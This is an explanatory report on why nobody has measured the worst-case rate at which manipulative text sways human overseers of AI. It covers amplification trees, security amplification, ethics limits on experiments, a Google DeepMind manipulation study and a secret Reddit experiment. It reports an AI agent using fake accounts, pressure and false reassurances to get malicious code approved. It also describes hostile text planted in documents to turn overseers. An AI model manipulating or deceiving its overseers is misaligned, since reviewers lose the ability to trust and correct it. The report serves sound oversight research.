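# Why the worst-case rate at which text can manipulate people remains unmeasured

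## What a worst-case manipulation rate is and why human overseers need one

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people check what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. A worst-case manipulation rate is the probability that misleading text gets a person to give the answer an adversary wants, when the adversary uses the most effective text available to it. Psychologists and political scientists have run many experiments on how much messages sway people on average, but no one has measured the worst-case rate. Some proposals for supervising very capable AI systems depend on this rate because they combine thousands of small human judgements into one large one.

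### Overseers and the ways to influence them

An overseer is a person whose judgement of an AI system's output helps to train, approve or correct that system, such as a contractor who rates chatbot replies or a doctor who can overrule a diagnostic program. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, argue that oversight also creates a new attack surface, meaning new points at which somebody can attack the system. An overseer needs to understand the system, have the power to intervene, control their own actions and intend the right things. A well-made message could damage an overseer's understanding or intentions without anyone breaking into a computer.

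According to Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. This happened in late July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The agent submitted the code from a false account with a harmless-sounding rationale, endorsed it from a second false account, emailed the maintainer to press for approval, and gave false reassurances to a user who asked questions. People noticed, and the attempt failed. One failure is little evidence of how often a better attempt would succeed. Yet, as Levy and colleagues point out, the usual protocols for getting safe work out of untrusted AI systems treat the human reviewer as scarce but reliable.

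An overseer can change their mind without oversight having failed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine. Manipulation bypasses or degrades the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation in which the speaker deliberately causes a false belief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction, with more weight on whether the target is fully aware of the influence, and includes the evasion of oversight among the possible harms.

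Outcomes alone do not show whether influence was manipulative, since a participant's belief may shift because of an honest point or a manipulative one. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy." A test for overseers can partly avoid this difficulty by using questions with a known correct answer, as Levy and colleagues propose, and having the adversary argue for a wrong one. How the message persuaded the overseer matters less if the overseer ends up approving sabotaged code.

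### Amplification trees and HCH

One person cannot judge everything an AI system might produce. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of work "beyond human scale". In the paper's proposed method, Iterated Amplification, a person receives a question, thinks of a useful sub-question, passes it to a model and reads the answer. The person repeats this a fixed number of times, then answers the original question. The model then learns to predict the answers the person wrote with its help. The improved model becomes the new helper, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of that one person.

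An amplification tree is such a team, in which a person answers a hard question by delegating sub-questions to copies of a person, or to models of one, who may delegate in turn. The standard idealised case is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a thought experiment introduced by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In HCH, a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they too had the machine. If asked to prove a conjecture, the person might see no proof but recognise that three lemmas would be enough. Three copies then get one lemma each, and a copy that is stuck splits its lemma further. The copies return their proofs up the tree until the person at the root can combine them. The process ends only if the copies pass on simpler questions than the ones they received.

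There is little evidence on how real people would perform in such a tree. Christiano and colleagues tested their training method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program instead of a person to split up the problems. They say the experiments don't show whether humans can break up interesting real tasks. The experiments also provide no evidence about manipulation, because no human judged anything in them.

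A hostile message could easily enter a tree. Suppose the root question is whether to install a control system that another AI designed, and the design document is a hundred pages long. The person at the root asks for a check of each chapter, and the copies below ask for checks of single pages. Page 60 contains a paragraph that the designing system wrote for whoever would read it. The copy checking that page reads the paragraph and stops cooperating. It may report that the page is sound. It may also repeat the paragraph's argument in its answer, where its parent will read it, or in new sub-questions. Hostile text can also arrive in the root question, if an outsider writes that question. And a copy working through an odd philosophical problem might come up with a derailing argument without any adversary being involved.

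*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) describes this spread as an answer that could "infect" the rest of the question tree. Its table of subjective ratings still puts the risk at medium for imitation-based amplification, compared with high for systems that learn directly from a reward model. Those systems earn reward by exploiting whatever judges them. A model that consults copies of itself has a reason to avoid questions likely to make it fail, though knowing its own weak points makes it highly able to exploit them.

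### Defining the rate

Suppose an adversary wants people in a group to give a particular answer to a question. The *attack class* $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of messages and conversation strategies that the adversary may use. Let $p_i(m)$ be the probability that person $i$ gives the adversary's answer after receiving message $m$. The worst-case rate for that person is the maximum of $p_i(m)$ over $\mathcal{A}$. The worst-case rate for a group has three versions, which differ in how much the adversary can tailor the attack to its target.

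The *universal* rate allows one message for everybody:

$$R_{\text{universal}} = \max_{m \in \mathcal{A}} \; \operatorname{mean}_i \; p_i(m)$$

The *personalised* rate allows a different message for each person:

$$R_{\text{personalised}} = \operatorname{mean}_i \; \max_{m \in \mathcal{A}} \; p_i(m)$$

The *adaptive* rate is defined like the personalised rate, but with a strategy $s$ in place of the message $m$. A strategy is a rule for choosing each next message based on everything the person has said so far. The universal rate is at most the personalised rate, which is at most the adaptive rate if sending one fixed message counts as a strategy.

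These rates may differ widely. Suppose an appeal to authority always works on half of a group and never on the other half, while an appeal to fear does the reverse. The universal rate is then 50% and the personalised rate is 100%. An adversary that knows nothing about its reader in advance can reach only 50% with a single message, but in a conversation it can ask a question or two, learn which half the reader is in, and reach 100%.

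In pure HCH every node is the same person, so a message that works on one node works on all of them, and the universal and personalised rates are the same. If members of the tree read only single short messages, the adversary at least cannot hold an adaptive conversation with any one of them. A rate therefore means little unless its attack class is stated, since a rate for fifty-word messages is almost no evidence about an hour of talk. The rate also needs a baseline, because some people will give the adversary's answer by honest mistake when nobody has tried to influence them.

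### One thousand sub-questions

A person who seems very dependable alone can still be too unreliable to use in a tree. If everyone in the tree asks ten sub-questions, there are 1,000 copies three levels below the root. If each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of them fails is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the individual failure rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

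But one corrupted node does not always corrupt the final answer. The parent may find the answer odd and ask again, or the answer may not affect the conclusion. Suppose each person who receives a corrupted answer passes its effect upward half the time. A failure at the bottom has to get past three people, so it reaches the root one time in eight, and the chance that any failure gets there is about 12%. If each person passes on only one corrupted answer in ten, the chance is about 0.1%. These numbers fit honest errors better than attacks, because a copy that has stopped cooperating can write its answer to persuade its parent. The probability that the parent passes the corruption on is then itself a manipulation rate.

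The weaker part of the example is its assumption that the copies fail independently. Suppose all 1,000 copies read the same message, drawn at random from a pool in which one message in a thousand manipulates this person. The chance of any failure drops from 63% to 0.1%, but when one copy fails, they all fail, and none is left to notice. If an adversary that knows the pool chooses the message instead, it will pick one that works, and the tree will fail every time. The average failure rate can therefore be 0.1% while the worst-case rate is 100%.

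### Reliability amplification and security amplification

Christiano treats these two kinds of failure as separate problems. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself working together, each of which might feel an irresistible urge to wreck the project one day in a million. Reliability amplification is the problem of combining such copies into a group that fails much more rarely, say one day in a billion. He has suggested, for example, having three copies each propose an action and then vote. In the best case, where two sound copies always recognise each other's proposals, the group fails only if at least two of the three copies fail, so a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ per copy becomes roughly $3\varepsilon^2$ for the group. For the tree above, 0.1% becomes about three in a million, and the chance of any failure among the 1,000 sub-questions drops from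 63% to about 0.3%.

Voting does not protect against a message that works on every copy. As Christiano describes it, if a clever argument manipulates one copy, showing it to ten makes all ten behave badly. Voting can even make manipulation more likely. If an argument works on each copy 90% of the time, it works on at least two out of three copies 97% of the time.

Security amplification is Christiano's name for the problem of making a group harder to attack than any of its members. An attack, in his usage, is a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively. His proposed solution relies on breaking messages up:

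1. Give every query a complexity, $k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$, where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that a well-meaning person asked to make up queries at random would come up with $Q$. With logarithms to base 2, a query of complexity 20 turns up about once in a million tries.
2. Break complex queries into simpler ones until only "foundational" queries remain, of complexity $k_0$ or less.
3. Hope that the simplest attack on one person has a complexity $k_A$ greater than $k_0$. No individual then reads anything complex enough to be an attack.
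4. Build groups out of groups, so that the simplest working attack becomes more complex each time.

Splitting lowers complexity because a sub-question such as "when did this event happen?" could come from many different parent questions, so a random process has many chances of producing it. Christiano calculates that if each query has 16 sub-queries, the argument works only if a sub-query discards about five bits of information about its parent. This means that someone who saw only the sub-query could guess the parent no more than one time in 32.

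The method makes the overseer less capable. For example, nobody in the tree looks at a whole French sentence, so the tree translates French worse than a single bilingual person would. Christiano describes the result as an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries, and leaves open whether enough copies of it could still solve hard problems. He expects somebody to replace his definition of complexity. He later concluded that his specific procedure for breaking up queries cannot work alone, though he still found the general approach plausible.

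Another difficulty is that an argument might wrongly convince a person and still convince them when they inspect a step-by-step record of how they came to accept it. Splitting and reviewing would not make such an argument harder to find. Christiano acknowledges this possibility but finds it hard to construct a plausible example, and he is unsure whether an argument that still convinced people after so much review should count as an attack.

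Christiano hopes to reach a point where "there are no attacks at any feasible level of complexity", so attacks may exist as long as they are too hard to find. He feels fairly safe relying on $10^8$ queries not containing an attack and quite unsafe with $10^{30}$, and does not know where in between the danger begins. He also sketches a test in which people try to write attacks. One person who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. He guesses that people looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, which would make a test equivalent to 100 million random queries feasible. He would be surprised if the search found an attack that worked on a careful, well-briefed overseer.

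All of this is judgement, since the post contains no results from such a search. The budget is also in human hours, and an AI adversary might not search the way ten employees do, especially if it can query a resettable model of a person. But the reply improves the definition, because a worst-case rate should come with a *search budget* $B$, which specifies how many candidate messages the adversary may try, and with how much feedback, before the attempt that counts. Let $R(B)$ be the success rate of the best message an adversary can find within that budget. Security amplification can work even if $R(B)$ rises to 100% for some astronomical $B$, but it requires $R(B)$ to stay very low for every budget a real adversary could have.

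### Two opposed expectations

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are hard to persuade. According to *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a page about his book *Not Born Yesterday*, virtually all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail. He credits this to "open vigilance", mental mechanisms that check claims against cues and accept those backed by the right evidence. The podcast 80,000 Hours introduced an interview with him by describing his view that people are, if anything, much too hard to influence.

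If this view is right, $R(B)$ stays close to the baseline for messages from strangers, and a bigger search budget adds little, because people don't go mainly by the words. Mercier's cases mostly involve one message sent to a whole public, so they bear more on the universal rate than on the other two. He also allows that minds can be changed. A critical *Book Review* on the site Traditions of Conflict quotes him as saying that this takes long-established trust, clearly demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. An AI system that has helped an overseer well for a year has the trust and the expertise, and it may be able to make unsound arguments look sound. The reviewer objects that Mercier underestimates how effective self-interested deception can be. *Risks from AI persuasion* draws a similar distinction. It gives an evolutionary argument that people are unlikely to change important actions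 after short dealings with parties they do not trust, but says the effects could be very large when people spend a lot of time with AI systems.

The opposite claim, that a strong enough optimiser could reliably hijack a reader, rests largely on analogy with machines. FAR.AI reports that its researchers trained an opponent for the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Ordinary opponents would never have exposed the weakness; finding it took a search aimed at that one program. FAR.AI raises the possibility that humans have such weaknesses too, and that they are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is, for now, a black box. On this view, $R(B)$ is low for small budgets and climbs towards 100% once the adversary can search widely enough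 or has a good enough model of its target. The analogy is suggestive at best, because KataGo, unlike a human reader, could not grow suspicious, ask a colleague or take a day to think.

The two views predict nearly the same success rate for weak attacks, so a low rate in an experiment with ordinary messages fits both. Their predictions differ when the search for manipulative text is intensive. Expert opinion does not settle the question either. Levy and colleagues surveyed eight researchers, who estimated on average that access to a scheming AI would make a decision that undermines human control about 20 to 30 percentage points more likely. For an engineer approving vulnerable code, one respondent put the increase below 5 points, largely because they expected other AI systems to catch the flaw, while several put it above 30.

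### Why existing studies leave the rate unknown

The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues is among the larger ones, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants in the main conditions rated a belief about policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, chatted for at least five turns with a model instructed to push one side, then rated the belief again and made small decisions about money. The experiment shares five features with most studies in the field, each of which leaves the worst-case rate unmeasured.

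- Research ethics rules out real harm to participants, so the outcomes under test are much milder than the ones that matter for oversight.
- Researchers report average effects, which can be small even if a few people are completely taken in.
- The messages are either fixed in advance or improvised by a model under instructions, without a search through many candidates for the most damaging one.
- The persuader is usually a general-purpose model following a prompt, and a system trained specifically to defeat human judgement might do much better.
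- Participants typically meet the persuader once, whereas an overseer may work with the same system every day for months.

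## What research ethics lets experimenters do to participants

At most universities and some companies, an experimenter who wants to measure how often the most damaging message would succeed must first get approval from an ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the US). Some of the conditions the committee sets to protect participants make people look harder to manipulate than they are, and others make them look easier.

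### From Milgram to the Common Rule

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers at Yale for what he said was a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a man in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the man was an accomplice. Milgram reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) that 26 of 40 participants continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read a description of the experiment expected about one person in a thousand to do so.

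Experts' predictions about Milgram's obedience experiment were wrong by a factor of several hundred, which is a good argument for running alarming experiments instead of guessing their results. But Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and stuttered, and none of them had agreed to be put under that kind of stress.

Worse conduct elsewhere led to formal rules. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers kept effective treatment from rural Black men to watch the disease run its course. A US national commission then wrote *The Belmont Report* (1979), which names three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means avoiding harm and maximizing benefit relative to risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

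The US Common Rule turns these principles into requirements for research that federal agencies conduct or fund (the current text is on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations). Companies that pay for their own studies often fall outside it, though some run their own ethics review committees.

### How the rules change the measured rate

A board may approve a study only if the researchers have minimised the risks, and if the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge. The easiest course is to keep the risk "minimal", which HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine tests. The Common Rule exempts some "benign behavioral interventions" from most of its requirements if they are brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have lasting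 ill effects. One of its examples is having participants decide how to divide a nominal sum of cash.

Experiments on manipulation therefore tend to end with a decision about a few dollars. Low stakes push the measured rate down if they force researchers to leave out the most effective attacks, such as a conversation that works by making someone desperate. They could also push it up, because people take less care over a dollar than over a decision that might get them fired. A message that works when a dollar is at stake might fail against an overseer who is worried about approving sabotaged code.

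Informed consent mostly lowers the rate of manipulation that a study measures. Researchers have to tell participants that they are in a study, explain its purpose and describe foreseeable risks, and people who know that a study is about manipulation will look out for it. How much this matters depends on which overseers the study is meant to represent. A contractor rating chatbot replies may suspect nothing, but a reviewer whose job is to catch a scheming AI should already be on guard, so a forewarned participant represents that reviewer better than an unsuspecting one.

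The commission allowed researchers to withhold some information from participants if the study needs it, if the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and if there is an adequate plan to debrief participants by explaining afterwards what really happened. The Common Rule's exemption for benign interventions covers deception only when participants agree in advance to be misled or kept unaware of the study's nature or purpose, which gives them a mild warning. The commission also wanted researchers to answer direct questions about the research truthfully. On a strict reading, a participant who asks whether the chatbot is secretly pushing one side should be told that it is. A real adversary would lie at that point, so experiments that follow this rule can't test some of an adversary's most effective tactics.

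Deference to the experimenter can inflate the measured rate of manipulation. A participant who knows that a university approved the study can sensibly assume that clicking "approve" won't cause anything terrible, and may also guess which result the researchers hope for and act accordingly. In one of Milgram's variations, the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone, and only about a fifth of participants went to 450 volts. If the experimenter's presence can matter that much, a manipulation study may partly measure trust in scientists.

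The right to withdraw can bias the measured rate in either direction. Suppose 100 people start a long conversation with a manipulative chatbot, and 20 would give in if everyone stayed to the end. If 30 of the other 80 get annoyed and leave, the rate among the 70 who finish is 29% instead of 20%. If instead ten of the 20 who would have given in become upset and leave, the rate among those who finish is 11%. Researchers can show this uncertainty by calculating the rate twice, once counting everyone who left as having resisted and once counting them as having given in. In the first example, that gives a range from 20% to 50%.

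Protecting vulnerable people has a clearer effect, because it can lead researchers to exclude those who are most easily manipulated. The Common Rule requires boards to take particular care with anyone prone to coercion or undue influence, and to add safeguards for them. It doesn't ban them from taking part, but leaving them out is simpler. If 20 of 1,000 people always fall for a certain message and the rest fall for it one time in a thousand, the overall rate is 2.1%. Screening out 18 of the 20 cuts the measured rate to 0.3%. The commission warned against choosing participants for their "manipulability" merely because it is convenient, but it allowed for reasons "directly related to the problem being studied", which a study of who is most susceptible would have. If a company screens its overseers in the same way, a screened sample may still give a fair estimate for them.

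Stopping rules keep researchers from observing the worst outcomes. Where appropriate, researchers must monitor the data for signs of harm, and an ethics board can halt a study that causes unexpected serious harm. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment under modern conditions. He screened out people whom the experience might hurt, told participants repeatedly that they could leave, and stopped everybody at 150 volts, the point at which the man in the other room first demands to be let out. Of his participants, 70% were ready to go on, against 82.5% in the comparable version of Milgram's experiment. Burger could not observe how many would have reached 450 volts, so he had to rely on Milgram's data, in which 79% of those who passed 150 volts went to the end. A manipulation study that stops at the first sign of harm also cannot measure how much further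 the harm would have gone, and there is no older study without such protections to estimate it from.

Debriefing limits what researchers can learn after the initial measurement, though it cannot change the measurement itself. They cannot leave a participant with a planted false belief for a year to study its effects. Debriefed participants may also join other studies, where they will probably be more suspicious.

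### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran a large experiment within these limits, consisting of nine studies on crowd-working platforms with 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. An internal Google DeepMind committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

About a third of the participants formed a control group. They turned over flip cards with short arguments, most or all of which favoured one side. The others talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. Under "explicit steering", the experimenters told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

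In each of the three domains, the researchers made small or imaginary stakes feel real:

- In public policy, participants discussed a national issue, such as work requirements for Medicaid in the United States. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a civic charity. The charity did not exist.
- In finance, they divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus of about $1 on their choice. Both funds were fictitious and nobody invested anything.
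- In health, they compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a few days. The supplements were fictitious too.

At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. To protect the cover story about the charities, the researchers did not let participants leave the browser window during the policy task. The restriction probably raised the measured rate, because an overseer who doubts a claim can normally look it up.

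The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high with the model as with the flip cards. Each table cell gives the ratio for explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. Ratios are in bold if their 95% confidence interval excludes 1, the value for no difference.

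| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief grew much stronger | **1.46** / **1.39** | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** |
| Belief flipped to the other side | **2.10** / **1.83** | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle (signing a petition, asking for an adviser) | **1.34** / **1.25** | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 |

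In finance, 327 of the 502 people (65%) who started out against the explicitly steered model's goal switched sides, compared with 35% of those who read flip cards. A switch could be as small as a move from 49 to 51 on the scale. For staking the bonus, the figures were 62% after explicit steering and 52% after the flip cards. In public policy, 15% donated after explicit steering and 12% after the flip cards.

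These numbers compare two ways of influencing people. The study had no group that nobody tried to influence, so it cannot show how many people would have changed their minds unprompted. The health cards were written as reviews from a focus group, and 46% of the people who read cards opposing their initial preference changed sides. The ratios for health may be low partly because these cards were persuasive, and partly because participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable.

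Telling the model to manipulate changed its behaviour much more than it changed the outcomes. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its responses under explicit steering contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. Across all three domains, nine of the twelve comparisons between the steering conditions showed no significant difference. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on the participant's sources of information were associated with more. The cue counts are rough because they come from a language model that matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases.

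Telling a model to use fear and guilt is a crude way to make it more persuasive, and ethical limits kept the model milder than it could have been, so the results with human participants don't show that manipulation adds little to one-sided argument. The team also ran conversations with simulated participants, played by a language model, where they could prompt the persuader "more adversarially than was acceptable in human studies". Under explicit steering, 64.5% of the persuader's responses in these conversations contained a manipulative cue. The rate was lower with human participants, and the researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants talk. Because no human read the messages from the simulated conversations, they aren't evidence of how well such a persuader would work on people.

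Akbulut and colleagues state that inducing real harm in human experiments is not defensible, and cite the Belmont Report. They therefore chose outcomes well short of the "significant harm" in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems. In Google DeepMind's own summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. She adds that the company is exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

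### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on Reddit users without their consent. The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user whose view changes awards the other person a "delta". *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the team used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 AI-written comments. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model ranked them, and the top-ranked reply was posted after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from their earlier posts.

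The accounts also used false identities. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* lists comments supposedly written by rape survivors, people who worked with trauma patients, and Black people opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* quotes an instruction in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics. Presumably they feared that the model would otherwise refuse.

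The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that the moderators objected mainly to the lack of informed consent. They asked the university to prevent publication, discipline the researchers and apologise. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

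The researchers defended the experiment by saying that the subject was so important to society that it was crucial to run such a study "even if it meant disobeying the rules" (eWeek, *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*). They read the comments before posting them, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). The university judged the risks to be minimal, but the researchers did not follow recommendations from its ethics committee, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

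US rules may not have applied to a Swiss university, but they are a useful comparison because they let a board waive consent. The risk must be minimal, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, the waiver must not harm participants' rights and welfare, and participants should be told the relevant facts afterwards where appropriate. The Zurich team could argue that the study was impracticable without a waiver because people behave differently when they know they may be talking to a machine. The condition on rights and welfare seems much harder to meet when a machine posing as a rape survivor argues with unsuspecting people, who may be survivors themselves. The importance of a topic also doesn't show that research on it must be done in secret.

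The experiment ran without consent, screening or forewarning, yet it produced little evidence and did not measure a worst-case rate. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The study has not been published, so that figure is weak evidence. It also comes from people who had asked strangers to change their minds and who risked nothing by awarding a delta. The researchers read each comment before it was posted, so they could withhold those most likely to do harm.

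### Whether riskier studies would be justified

Consent might still make a more dangerous experiment acceptable. The commission wrote that interests other than the participant's may occasionally be enough to justify the risks, so long as the participant's rights are protected. When a study carries a significant risk of serious impairment, boards should usually look for a likely benefit, but in rare cases they may consider "the manifest voluntariness of the participation" instead. If companies rely on overseers to approve the work of very capable systems, those overseers will face manipulative text anyway, with no debriefing and nobody monitoring them. Experiments with a few well-informed volunteers could show how bad the problem is before thousands of people face it at work.

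Searching for the most damaging message raises two problems with consent that ordinary risky research doesn't. First, people can only agree to risks that somebody can describe, and the search is meant to find effects nobody has seen yet. Second, a patient in a drug trial who feels ill can decide to stop, but manipulation impairs the reasoning behind that decision, so the right to withdraw protects participants less as the manipulation becomes more effective.

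An independent observer with the power to end the session would help. The commission recommended a similar safeguard for people who cannot judge for themselves, a third party who watches the research and can take them out of it. But an observer could miss a slow change of mind, or read the same text and be manipulated by it. Recruitment is also difficult because the most relevant volunteers, people who already review AI systems for a living, may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer. The commission treated pressure from people in authority as a threat to voluntary consent.

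The present limits seem right, mainly because researchers have not yet done all the useful work they permit. The commission wanted risks reduced to those that the research objective requires. Much of what is unknown about worst-case manipulation concerns how hard the adversary searches for a message, and researchers can study that with [harmless actions](#) instead of harmful ones. The case for a riskier study would be stronger if such experiments found a message that reliably worked and the main unknown was whether it would also work when the stakes were high. Until then, exposing volunteers to serious harm would teach researchers little. The drawback of waiting is that nobody knows how safe human oversight is, and developers may deploy systems that depend on it in the meantime.

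### Publishing a message that works

A successful experiment could also harm people who never took part. If researchers found a short text that made most careful readers approve bad code, anyone who obtained it could use it. Software companies can fix a flaw once somebody reports it, but there is no comparable fix for readers, and a warning might not protect them.

The Common Rule lets review boards count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, but tells them not to treat the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge as research risks. A board could therefore approve a search for a dangerous message without asking what would happen once the message was public. HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* notes that in practice, however, boards commonly consider risks to people outside a study and to their communities.

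In the Zurich case, the researchers withheld their results, but the messages are public. Reddit let the moderators release an archive, and Jaidka and Ahmed have published a version containing 1,532 comments labeled by rhetorical tactic. About two thirds of the comments refer to somebody's social identity or claim one for the writer. The danger from releasing the comments is probably small, since each one answered a particular post and the archive does not show which model or experimental condition produced it. According to The Decoder, the moderators had a different worry, that publication would encourage more experiments of this kind.

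If a message were really dangerous, it would make sense for researchers to publish its success rate, the kind of participants and how much searching it took to find the message, but share the text only with a few trusted groups that could repeat the test. Other scientists would then have to take more on trust. If researchers published only the attacks that failed, people would look harder to manipulate than they are.

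## Why average effects do not reveal rare failures

A message's average effect is the difference in mean outcome between people who received the message and people who did not. Experimenters who measured only this would learn little about the worst case, even if an ethics committee let them try anything. If one overseer in a thousand approves whatever a message tells them to approve, the average barely changes, but a failure rate that low can still ruin a large amplification tree.

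### The standard experiment

A typical persuasion experiment has five steps:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement, say that the government should raise the minimum wage, from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each participant at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. The treatment group talks with a persuader who argues for the statement, while the control group talks about something unrelated.
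4. Everyone rates the statement again.
5. The researchers compare the two groups' mean ratings, usually with a statistical adjustment for the first ratings.

Random assignment makes the difference in means between the groups an unbiased estimate of the average effect. The average is often the right measure for a charity or political campaign, which mostly cares how much support it gains in total.

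The treatment group could end up 5 points higher on average in several ways. Every participant may have moved up by 5 points, which would change few decisions. Or nine in ten may not have moved at all, while the tenth moved up by 50, from firm disagreement to firm agreement. Or half may have moved up by 30 points while the other half, annoyed, moved down by 20.

The spread of the ratings, measured by their standard deviation, can sometimes show whether a treatment moved everyone a little or a few people a lot. Suppose the control group's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. If everyone in the treatment group moves by 5 points, the standard deviation stays at 25. If a random tenth of them move by 50 points, it rises to about 29, which a study with several hundred participants could detect. But if only one participant in a thousand moves by 50 points, the mean rises by 0.05 and the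 standard deviation rises to 25.05. No study of ordinary size could distinguish either change from noise.

Researchers sometimes compare the groups at several points of the scale instead of only at the mean. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment with personalised AI-assisted stories about policy risks, used this method to compare how relevant people felt an issue was to their own lives. The effect was mostly at the low end of the scale, where fewer people in the treatment group felt that the issue had very little to do with them. This comparison is more informative than a mean, but it is still between groups, so it can miss changes in individuals. For example, if two people would give ratings of 30 and 70 without a message, and the message makes them swap ratings, the mean, the spread and every percentile stay the same even though each person's rating has changed by 40 points.

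### Bounds on the share of people a message switched

The effect of a message on one person is the difference between what that person does after reading it and what the same person would have done without it. Only one of these happens, so nobody can observe the effect. A rating taken before the message is an imperfect substitute for the missing outcome, because people's ratings change anyway. A participant whose rating moves by 50 points may have misread the question the first time. The control group shows how common such jumps are without the message, but not which jumps in the treatment group the message caused.

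If the outcome is a yes or a no, the data do put limits on how many people a message switched. On the day of the experiment, each participant belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Answer without the message | Answer with the message | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already persuaded | yes | yes | $a$ |
| Switched | no | yes | $s$ |
| Repelled | yes | no | $r$ |
| Never persuaded | no | no | $n$ |

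Let $p_1$ be the share who say yes in the treatment group and $p_0$ the share in the control group. Then $p_1 = a + s$ and $p_0 = a + r$, and subtracting gives $s = p_1 - p_0 + r$. Since $r$ cannot be negative, at least $p_1 - p_0$ of the people switched. The switched people all say yes with the message and no without it, so there cannot be more of them than $p_1$ or more than $1 - p_0$. Therefore

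$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)$$

As Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed, nobody can narrow this range without further data or assumptions.

For example, suppose 48% of people say yes with the message and 10% would have said yes without it. The message then switched between 38% and 48% of people from no to yes. The figure is 38% if everyone who would have said yes without the message still did, and 48% if the message led all of them to say no.

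If a researcher assumes that the message pushes nobody the wrong way, $r$ is zero and the range shrinks to a single value, 38%. Economists who study persuasion often make this assumption. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, use it to calculate a "persuasion rate", the share of people who switch among those who would otherwise have said no:

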